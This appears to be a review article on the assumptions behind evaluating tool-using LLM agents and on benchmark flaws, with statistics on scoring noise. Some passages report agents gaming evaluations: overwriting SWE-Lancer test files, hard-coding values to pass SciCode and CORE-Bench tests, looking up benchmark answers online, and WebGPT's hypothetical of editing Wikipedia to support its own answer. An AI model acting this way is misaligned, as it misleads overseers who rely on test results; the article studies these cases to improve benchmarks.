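# Evaluation assumptions in research on tool-using LLM agents, and what happens when they are relaxed

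## What did the early agent studies hold fixed?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Many of its actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as a search engine, a database query or a code runner. Three papers from 2022 and 2023, which introduced the methods ReAct, Toolformer and Reflexion, shaped how researchers build and test such agents. Researchers still use these papers as a starting point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, introduces tool use through Toolformer.

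In these papers, the experimenter typically gives the agent a task, lets it take a handful of steps, grades the outcome, and resets the environment before the next task. The score measures the agent's skill only if several other conditions hold. For example, the model must stay the same across tasks, and the tools must return true results. These conditions are evaluation assumptions, and relaxing one means letting the thing it holds fixed vary. Some papers depend on assumptions they don't state, which makes them easy to miss when someone applies the score to a new setting.

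### The agent loop

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle returns. A customer writes that she has sent back order 4417 and wants her money back. The agent's initial instruction consists of the shop's refund policy and the customer's message. Its first action is to call an order-lookup tool with the number 4417. The resulting observation is a record showing that the order was for one kettle, that the customer paid $40 by card, and that the kettle has been back in the warehouse since Monday. The policy allows refunds on returned goods, so the agent's next action is to call the refund tool for $40 on that order. The payment system confirms the refund, and the agent writes to the customer and stops.

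The model only produces text. The code around it, known as the harness, supplies the prompts and tools, manages context and memory, and determines when to call the model. When the model writes a refund request, the harness makes the actual call and adds the reply to the model's input. The environment is everything the agent's actions can read or change during a test, here the order database, the payment ledger and the customer's inbox. An episode is one attempt at one task, from a set starting state to a final grade. The grader is the program, model or person that determines whether the episode succeeded. For this task, it could be a short script that checks that the ledger shows exactly one refund of $40 on order 4417. The experimenter then restores the database, so the next episode begins with no record of the kettle's refund.

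*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the loop formally. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. When the agent makes the refund call, the context holds the instruction, the lookup and the order record.

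### Three founding designs

ReAct (Yao et al.) adds the space of language, $L$, to the set $A$ of actions the agent can take in its environment, so that a step can also be a "thought". A thought such as "the kettle is back, so the policy allows a refund" is added to the context from which the agent picks its next action, but changes nothing outside the agent.

For question answering, the agent had three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of the requested Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. *Lookup* returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and *finish* submitted an answer. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, which learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facs from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time. The same model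 did slightly better, at 29.4%, when it reasoned step by step without tools. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for step-by-step reasoning without tools.

The gains were larger where the agent had to act. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. Over 134 unseen games, ReAct succeeded 71% of the time with the best of six prompt sets and 57% on average. The same agent without thoughts reached 45% at best. In WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40% of 500 test instructions, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans. The paper's abstract reports a 34-point improvement on ALFWorld, based on comparing ReAct's best prompt set with the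 best of eight runs of an earlier system, which scored 37%. The lead is 20 points if ReAct's average is used instead.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to insert tool calls into its own text. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and wrote a handful of examples for each tool. GPT-J then annotated a large body of web text with possible calls, and the researchers ran those calls. They kept a call only if its result made the words that followed easier to predict, which they tested by checking whether $L^- - L^+$ reached a set threshold. Here $L^+$ is the model's loss given the call and its result, and $L^-$ is the lower of its losses with no call and with a call whose result is missing. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the remaining calls to produce Toolformer. At test time, the harness interrupts the model whenever it writes the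 marker that requests a result, runs the tool, and inserts the answer.

Toolformer had five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator for the four basic operations, a search engine over a fixed copy of Wikipedia, a translator and a calendar. It scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems. The same model scored 14.8% with tool calls disabled, and GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. GPT-3 stayed ahead on general question answering. Toolformer barely counts as an agent by the definition above, because Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input and the model could not feed one tool's output into another. It could have looked up order 4417 but not then issued a refund based on the result.

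*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent retry a task after failing. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model writes a short note on what went wrong and adds it to a memory that holds between one and three notes. The environment then resets, and the actor starts over with the notes in its prompt. The model's weights do not change. In one ALFWorld episode, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. The model then wrote a note to go to the desk with the lamp first, and the second attempt succeeded.

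The number of attempts differed from test to test, and the scores mean different things as a result:

- On ALFWorld, the agent solved 130 of 134 games over 12 consecutive trials. That was 22 percentage points above a ReAct agent that could retry but kept no notes.
- On 100 HotPotQA questions, the agent could retry until it had failed three times in a row, and accuracy rose by about 20 points. The gain depended on the model. With a ReAct actor it was 25 points for text-davinci-003 (from 30% to 55%) and 12 for GPT-4 (from 39% to 51%).
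- On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the score was 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. The agent wrote up to six tests of its own, revised its program in response to them, and only then submitted it. The account of the programming experiments sets no number of revisions.

Shinn and colleagues report the HumanEval figure as pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, because the agent submits once and never sees the official tests beforehand. The ALFWorld figure, 130 of 134, is cumulative over a dozen tries, so it is not comparable with ReAct's 71%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone, scoring 77.1% against 80.1%. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four trials because they saw no sign of improvement. How well Reflexion works depends heavily on the quality of the feedback.

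### What the set-ups had in common

| Study and test | Model | Tools | What the agent could change | Length of an episode | Reset | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: HotpotQA, FEVER | PaLM-540B, frozen | Wikipedia search and lookup | Nothing outside its context | At most 7 steps (HotpotQA) or 5 (FEVER) | After each question | Match with a stored answer or label |
| ReAct: ALFWorld, WebShop | PaLM-540B, frozen | Game commands; shop search and buttons | Objects in a simulated house; a simulated purchase | One household task or one purchase | After each game or instruction | Task completion; match with the required attributes |
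| Toolformer | GPT-J, fine-tuned and then fixed | Five text-in, text-out tools | Nothing outside its own text | At most one tool call | After each input | String or number matching |
| Reflexion: ALFWorld | GPT-3 | Game commands | Objects in a simulated house; its own notes | About 30 actions per trial, 12 trials | After each trial, with up to 3 notes kept | Task completion |
| Reflexion: HotPotQA | Several GPT models | Wikipedia search (ReAct version) | Its own notes | Retries until 3 failures in a row | After each attempt, with up to 3 notes kept | Exact match with a stored answer |
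| Reflexion: HumanEval | GPT-4 | Code runner | Its program and its notes | Revisions guided by its own tests | After each problem, with 1 note kept between revisions | Official tests |

Four assumptions follow from the columns: a fixed model version, trusted tools, a constrained environment and short execution. These usually come with two more: a correct grader and a single run per task.

| Assumption | In the refund example | Status in the three papers |
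|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | One release of one model serves every test customer | Stated as part of the method, implicit as a limit on the result |
| Trusted tools | The lookup returns the true record for order 4417 | Implicit |
| Constrained environment | Nobody else touches the order, and the money is not real | Stated in part, as a safety measure |
| Short execution | Two calls and a reply, then a restored database | Stated as a setting, implicit as a limit on the result |
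| Correct grader | The script passes an episode only if the refund was right | Implicit, with some failures reported |
| Single run per task | The agent handles the order once, and that attempt counts | Implicit |

In ReAct, Yao and colleagues call their model "frozen", and Shinn and colleagues present Reflexion's lack of weight updates as an advantage. Both groups treat the fixed model as a convenience, since prompting takes fewer resources than training. Neither concludes that its scores apply only to the model it tested, though ReAct's appendix gives a reason to. Because outsiders could not use PaLM, Yao and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-3. With the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, success on ALFWorld rose from 70.9% with PaLM to 78.4% with GPT-3.

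No experiment in the three papers deliberately makes a tool return false information. When Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of ReAct's HotpotQA failures by hand, they attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing or nothing useful, but they had no category for searches that returned false information. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that their search engine often returned clearly poor matches. They also suggest that leaving a few useless calls in the training data may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly, which is about as close as the three papers come to considering whether a tool can be trusted.

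In ReAct's ethics statement, Yao and colleagues say they restricted the agent to Wikipedia and WebShop to keep it away from private information and harmful actions, and they point out that models "cannot really buy products on WebShop". Shinn and colleagues likewise advise others to run generated code in isolation. The stated purpose in both cases is to prevent harm, but a restricted environment also helps measurement. In ALFWorld, for example, nobody else moves objects while the agent is looking for them.

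Limits on length also had practical reasons. Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because they found that extra steps did not help. Only 0.84% of correct runs on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used all the steps allowed. Schick and colleagues allowed one call per input to keep the model from calling tools forever. Shinn and colleagues capped the memory because the model's input could hold only so much text. None of the three groups set out to study short runs. Yao and colleagues describe ALFWorld and WebShop as tasks with long horizons, and a long ALFWorld game took an expert program more than 50 steps.

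The grader assumption was already failing in the original experiments. One HotpotQA question asks about the size of a hotel that had grown since the answer was recorded. ReAct found the current figure on the live web, but it did not match the outdated label. In the hand-sorted sample, 29% of ReAct's failures were right answers that did not match the label precisely. The sample contained only 50 failures, so the percentage is rough, but it suggests that exact matching understated ReAct's accuracy by a fair amount. Reflexion's HotpotQA test used exact matching both to compute the final score and to tell the agent when to try again, so a wrong label could mislead the agent as well as distort its score.

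ReAct and Toolformer mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word, so a second run with the same prompt would give much the same text. A single run still hides how much results vary between prompts. On ALFWorld, ReAct's six prompt sets scored between 48% and 71% with the same model and games, although they differed only in which worked examples they contained and in what order. Reflexion's 12 trials trace one learning curve, because each trial builds on the notes from earlier ones. Measuring reliability would require separate attempts from the same starting point. Reflexion did average over eight trials in an appendix, for a weaker model called starchat-beta, which scored 26% both with and without the method.

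### Early exceptions

One early study that broke these conditions came before ReAct. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser with live web access in both training and testing. The agent could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, for up to 100 actions in the main tests. The researchers had it generate many answers and kept the one that a trained scoring model ranked highest. They suggest this worked well partly because the web environment is unpredictable and the agent visits more sites across many attempts.

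Human labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Two labelers judging the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time, so human grading was not error-free either. Because the model used the live web, the evaluation also needed a rule for judging answers when facts had changed. For one comparison, labelers were instructed to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years.

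WebGPT could read web pages but do almost nothing else on the web. It could not fill in forms, for example. Nakano and colleagues explain that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model discovered it. They judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, but argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should grow with the models' capabilities, even during training.

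Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, let an agent carry its progress from one task to the next instead of starting each task afresh. The agent plays Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things, by writing small programs. It stores the programs that work in a skill library for reuse in later tasks. A run lasted up to 160 rounds of prompting, during which the agent chose its own tasks. If its character died, it came back with its inventory intact. In a further test, the researchers reset the world and emptied the inventory but let the agent keep its library. It then crafted a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts, after 36 rounds on average.

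In other respects Voyager was stricter than the founding papers. Wang and colleagues named the exact model release, gpt-4-0314, and ran every method three times. Voyager reached diamond tools, the hardest level of the game's tool sequence, in only one of its three runs. The environment was a game that the researchers call safe and harmless. A second copy of GPT-4 decided whether each task had succeeded, which determined which programs entered the library. It sometimes made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

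*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the small, controlled set of tools with real web services. Its dataset, ToolBench, which *ToolGate* (2026) still describes as "a widely adopted benchmark", draws on RapidAPI, a marketplace where outside developers offer application programming interfaces (APIs), which are services that other programs can call. Qin and colleagues collected 53,190 APIs, but to make the tools trustworthy enough to use, they had to remove those that returned errors or did not work properly, which left 16,464. Because the services changed over time, no stored answer would stay correct, so they used ChatGPT to grade the attempts. It agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of judgments about whether an attempt had succeeded.

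ToolLLM also says that a comparison between models must use the same version of the APIs, which is the plainest early statement of a condition the founding papers left unsaid. Qin and colleagues could not enforce this condition because other people owned the services and kept changing them.

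## Why does holding these things fixed make agents measurable?

A score of 62% estimates how often one agent succeeds in one environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents and their environments in the standard notation of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. An environment has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. For the shop's refund agent, a state is everything its environment contains at one moment. If the agent calls the refund tool while the payment system is working, the next state will almost certainly have one more refund in the ledger.

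The agent sees only part of the state, and a second rule gives the probability of each observation it may receive. Tools affect both rules, so from here on $P$ stands for the pair. The quantity of interest is the success rate of one policy $\pi$, the agent's rule for choosing actions, under one $P$:

$$\theta(\pi, P) = \text{average over tasks of } \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{task}, \pi, P)$$

The share of $n$ test tasks that the agent solves estimates $\theta$ with a standard error (typical chance error) of about $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. For a score of 62% on 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points.

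The test measures a single policy $\pi$ only if the model and the harness both stay the same, because both are part of the policy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the evaluation of an agent as a test of the harness and the model working together. If the provider replaced the model halfway through the test, and the old version solved 70% of its tasks and the new one 54%, the overall score of 62% would not be the success rate of either version.

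When the tools are trusted, the test has a single, known $P$. If the order lookup starts returning stale records, the agent faces a different $P$, even though its instructions and tasks are the same. ToolBench-X, a later benchmark, makes this explicit by defining one transition rule for clean tools and another for perturbed ones.

A closed environment lets the experimenter restore the same starting state before every episode. In an open one, a human employee might refund order 4417 during the test, and the right action would change from issuing a refund to explaining that one was already on its way. A closed environment also makes mistakes harmless. Li and colleagues cite cost, safety and the impossibility of repeating real events as reasons to test agents in simulated environments.

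Short episodes make it practical to run many trials, which matters because halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. Run one after another, 200 two-minute episodes take under seven hours, while 200 week-long episodes would take almost four years. The standard error formula also assumes that trials are independent, which resets only partly ensure. For example, twenty tasks about the same confusing clause in the refund policy will tend to succeed or fail together. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the formula for groups of related tasks like these.

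### Comparing two agents

Suppose two agents attempt the same 200 tasks. The first solves 124 (62%) and the second solves 112 (56%).

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 94 | 30 |
| First agent fails | 18 | 58 |

The simplest analysis ignores the fact that the tasks were the same, and adds the two agents' variances:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

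A paired analysis takes the difference on each task, which is $+1$ on 30 tasks, $-1$ on 18 and $0$ on the other 152. The average difference is still 0.06, and the average squared difference is $48/200 = 0.24$, so

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 - 0.06^2}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

Pairing cuts the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.4, about as much as doubling the number of tasks would. The same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both agents, so pairing cancels out much of the luck in the choice of tasks. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the reduction depends on a positive correlation between the two sets of results. The size of the reduction here is typical. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the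 paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which is also 3.4 points in this example.

Even so, the first agent's lead is only 1.7 paired standard errors, short of the conventional 1.96. Repeating the runs can help because some of the noise in a score comes from the model answering the same task differently each time. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces only prediction noise, but that was the larger part in most of Wang's paired comparisons. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowers that to about 8 points, and pairing plus averaging to between 2 and 4. Experimenters can repeat a task with an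 agent by resetting its context and environment, whereas a person, as Wang points out, can't forget the first attempt.

Prediction noise is large for agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using three models and two harnesses. The pass@1 score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points can therefore be due to chance alone.

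These calculations all assume that both agents faced the same $P$. Suppose the two agents are equally good, and with working tools each would solve 124 tasks: 106 that both solve and 18 that only it solves. The first agent runs without trouble, but the order-lookup tool goes down during the second agent's later run, and that agent fails 12 of the tasks that both would have solved. The results are then 94 tasks solved by both, 30 by the first agent only, 18 by the second only and 58 by neither, which is the table above. No statistical test on that table can distinguish an outage from a difference in ability. A larger test would make the false lead look conclusive, because with 2,000 tasks and the same share lost to the outage, the gap would still be 6 points but the paired standard error would fall to 1.1 points. Running both agents on each task at the same time would help, because an outage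 would then probably hit both.

For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings for computing resources, from strict limits to none. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, and the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Crashes explain only part of the gap. Raising the limits to three times the benchmark's specification removed most of the errors without clearly changing the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources let the agent use methods that had not been feasible. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured this effect.

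Infrastructure can also change which tasks count. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model evaluations, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model's score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23 tasks.

### How ToolBench decayed

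ToolBench's $P$ changed gradually, rather than in a single outage, as the owners of its web services altered or withdrew them. Within months of the benchmark's release, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested each ToolBench API with a call written by GPT-4, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. That figure overstates the decay, because about 26% of the calls failed due to errors in ToolBench's own processed documentation, which Guo and colleagues fixed. The remaining 30% or so failed for reasons such as dead connections, missing services, changed parameters and refused authorization.

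Guo and colleagues also reran four of the original agents on one group of 200 tasks, with the same model versions and settings. ToolLLaMA, a model that Qin and colleagues had trained to use these tools, originally passed 57.0% of the tasks but passed 34.0% in the rerun. It used a search method that backs up and tries another route after a failure. GPT-3.5 with the same search method went from 54.5% to 53.2%. ToolLLaMA therefore went from 2.5 percentage points ahead of GPT-3.5 to 19.2 points behind it.

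The tools may not account for the whole change, since the grader was also unreliable, and three runs of the GPT-3.5 search agent scored between 46.5% and 55.0%. To isolate the effect of the tools, Guo and colleagues switched to a stronger grader and disabled up to half of the tools that still worked, and scores fell considerably.

Their replacement, StableToolBench, puts a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. When the agent makes a call, the server first looks for a stored response to an identical call. If there isn't one, it tries the real API. If that also fails, GPT-4 generates a response from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples, and the server saves it for next time. Guo and colleagues also limited the test to the 765 of the original 1,100 tasks that a panel of three models had judged solvable. With this server in place, disabling half of the working tools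 made almost no difference. GPT-4 with search scored 69.7% with all of them running and 69.9% with half of them down.

Researchers still use StableToolBench, for example to test compact data formats for agents in *Notation Matters* (2026). *LiveMCPBench* (2025) reports that most tests of tool use rely on simulated APIs because real ones are unstable.

Caching and simulation give up several things in return, including factual accuracy. A cached weather report is out of date, and a simulated one is made up. Guo and colleagues accept this and argue that a simulated API only needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the real one. That is enough to test whether an agent calls the right tool and uses the result sensibly, but not whether its answer is correct.

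Conditions also differ slightly between agents. Agents whose past calls had helped fill the cache found a stored response about 97% of the time. For newer models the rate was between 76% and 91%, so they relied more on live or simulated responses, which makes the quality of the simulator matter. A follow-up paper, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), compared real and simulated tools on 158 tasks whose APIs all worked. Agents scored much lower when GPT-4o simulated the tools than when they used the real ones. When the simulator was a smaller model trained on about 95,000 examples of API requests and responses, most of them real, agents' scores were close to those with real tools.

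A stable server also hides failures that agents would meet in real use. The 2025 simulator does not reproduce connection failures, and Guo and colleagues found that searching and retrying helped less than they had expected. GPT-4o averaged 30.9% with search and 32.0% without. They think this is probably because fewer calls failed, which left less for retrying to fix. If so, making the test more repeatable also made it worse at measuring how well agents recover from errors.

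### Comparing models and comparing products

Even with perfectly stable tools, two agents can score differently because of their harnesses. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma at the end, a strict harness rejects the call while a lenient one repairs it, so the same output can fail in one test and succeed in another. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, therefore argue that researchers should compare models in one standard harness. Prompts, memory, the handling of tool calls and the environment would be the same for every model, while each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. The standard would have numbered versions, and researchers would not directly compare scores from different versions. Zhu and colleagues liken this to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air's speed, density and temperature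 constant so that only the shape of the wing varies.

The obvious objection to fixed test conditions is that nobody uses a model under them. Someone choosing a coding agent chooses a whole product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, whose harness the company has tuned to its own model. Epoch AI similarly argues that a test of the best current abilities has to use leading products, although this makes results harder to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues agree that companies should keep developing their own harnesses, but they object to using a product to rank models, because a rival's model inside Claude Code would be judged partly on how well it works with a harness built for another model.

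The two sides are answering different questions. If $m$ is the model and $h$ the harness, a comparison of models estimates

$$\theta(m_1, h_0, P) - \theta(m_2, h_0, P)$$

with one shared harness $h_0$, and a comparison of products estimates

$$\theta(m_1, h_1, P) - \theta(m_2, h_2, P)$$

with each model in its own. The first can be positive and the second negative without any error in either, if $h_2$ brings out more in its model than $h_1$ does. Zhu and colleagues extend the distinction to four questions:

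| Question | Fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does better in a given harness? | Harness, tools, environment and budget | The model |
| Which complete agent does better? | Tasks, environment and outside rules | The model and everything in its harness |
| How sensitive is a model to its harness? | The model | The harness, which the researchers vary on purpose |
| How robust is a complete agent? | The whole agent | Outside conditions, such as noise in what the agent observes |

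A shared harness can also affect the results. In early tests for *Notation Matters*, the prompt asked models to put a new data format inside the "Thought" and "Action" labels that ReAct made common. The labels led the models to fall back on JSON, their usual format for tool calls, and the researchers had to rewrite the prompt to get the models to use the new format. A standard harness will contain many choices like this, and some will suit one model better than another. A comparison in a shared harness can therefore show only that one model did better in that harness, and Zhu and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. This is still useful for someone choosing a model to build a new product on, but the second comparison is the relevant one for someone choosing a finished product to buy.

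### The cost of control

Zhu and colleagues accept that controlled environments are less realistic, but they compare a controlled test to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to do well on the job. Anthropic's work on computing resources gives a reason to doubt this, because a model that fails a test under a tight memory limit could do well on a computer with more memory. In one Terminal-Bench task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some language models start by installing a standard set of Python packages. This approach works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory.

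A high score can mislead in the same way. Suppose the first agent in the example above gives up whenever a lookup fails, while the second tries once more. The test's tools never fail, so the first agent leads by 62% to 56%. In the real shop, each task needs one successful lookup, and one lookup in five fails at random. The first agent loses a fifth of the tasks it would have solved, so its success rate drops to about 50%. The second loses only one in 25, when both lookups fail, and drops to about 54%. A test with 20,000 tasks would cut the standard error to about a third of a point, but the first agent would still score higher despite doing worse in this shop.

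## Did the benchmarks meet their own conditions?

The calculations so far assume that an episode passes exactly when the agent did the job. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this assumption into two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if agents can succeed if and only if they have the ability it targets. It has outcome validity if the grade correctly shows whether the agent succeeded.

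Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund on a kettle she hasn't returned. The agent should refuse, and the grading script checks that the ledger shows no refund. An agent that never read her message would also pass, so the task lacks task validity. If another script searched the ledger for "$40" while the payment system wrote "40.00", it would fail agents that issued correct refunds, and the test would lack outcome validity.

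Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned these conditions, plus a set of reporting standards, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to see how much the flaws mattered:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
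| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench | Write programs for graphics chips | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
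| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operate a desktop computer | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| WebArena | Use websites | Loose text matching and an unvalidated LLM grader | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |

The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are scores that a cheating or idle agent could get, so they don't measure the error in real agents' scores. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password and replace each test with one that always passes. The idle agent's 38% on τ-bench is still a problem for the benchmark, because an agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35%. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence of actual error, since the first comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had written and the second from testing a real agent.

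### Wrong answers in τ-bench's key

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent looks up and changes records for an airline or a shop. The grader mainly compares the final database with the one a reference solution produces. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 50 airline and 115 retail tasks by hand and found that some reference solutions broke the benchmark's policies. One retail solution exchanged an item for an identical one, although the shop only allows exchanges for a different option. One airline solution gave a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policies would fail both tasks.

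According to Cuadron and colleagues, such errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 airline and 53 retail tasks. For example, one customer has to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking hosted at Princeton University, now lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The highest accuracy on that page is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26 tasks. Errors in the answer key may not explain the whole difference, because some of the excluded tasks may also have been harder.

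### What happened during the runs

A sound task can still go wrong when an agent attempts it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built HAL, a shared system for running many agents. They did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and used a language model to search the logs from several benchmarks for suspicious behavior.

In AssistantBench, agents research questions on the open web. In eight cases, the agent found the benchmark's answer in a paper or in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to get past the tests in SciCode, which covers scientific programming, and CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published computational results. Grading only the final answer can't distinguish these shortcuts from real work.

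Eight cases are few among so many runs. Obstacles in the environment, such as crashed browsers, missing files and unavailable packages, were much more common, occurring in 56% of failed runs on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode and 40% on CORE-Bench. Kapoor and colleagues say they can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the obstacle, and 28% of the successful runs on SciCode hit one too. The log search is also imperfect. When people checked samples of two other kinds of flag, they agreed with 87% to 100% of them, but they did not estimate how many cases the search missed.

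Kapoor and colleagues also learned from the logs that an agent in τ-bench's official code had worked examples in its prompt, some of which came from the test itself. By then they had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they withdrew the results.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software, and found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work, and in the other seven the task was broken. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

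| Benchmark | Recorded failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

AssistantBench's broken tasks involved search engine errors and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery. WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business application, had no wrong verdicts in the sample.

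If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, an agent that scored 40% would have a true success rate of about 46%, provided all its recorded successes were genuine. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they can't tell whether the recorded successes were genuine. The 15.3% is also uncertain because reviewers disagreed, which the confidence interval doesn't account for. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer.

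### How a grader produced a 13-point gap

A shared system like HAL removes many differences between tests, but it can add errors of its own. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed some of HAL's results from its published logs. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses. Tool-Calling was specific to this benchmark, while Generalist worked on several. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist trailed by 13 points, as if a general-purpose harness cost that much accuracy. The gap arose in four steps:

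1. τ-bench grades an episode only once it formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a marker that the conversation is over.
2. Generalist does its work, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Unless it has transferred the customer to a human along the way, the episode usually has no formal end, because the simulated customer rarely answers that message with the marker.
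3. The grader then never runs, and the system stores a zero.
4. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's, so Generalist received far more of these automatic zeros.

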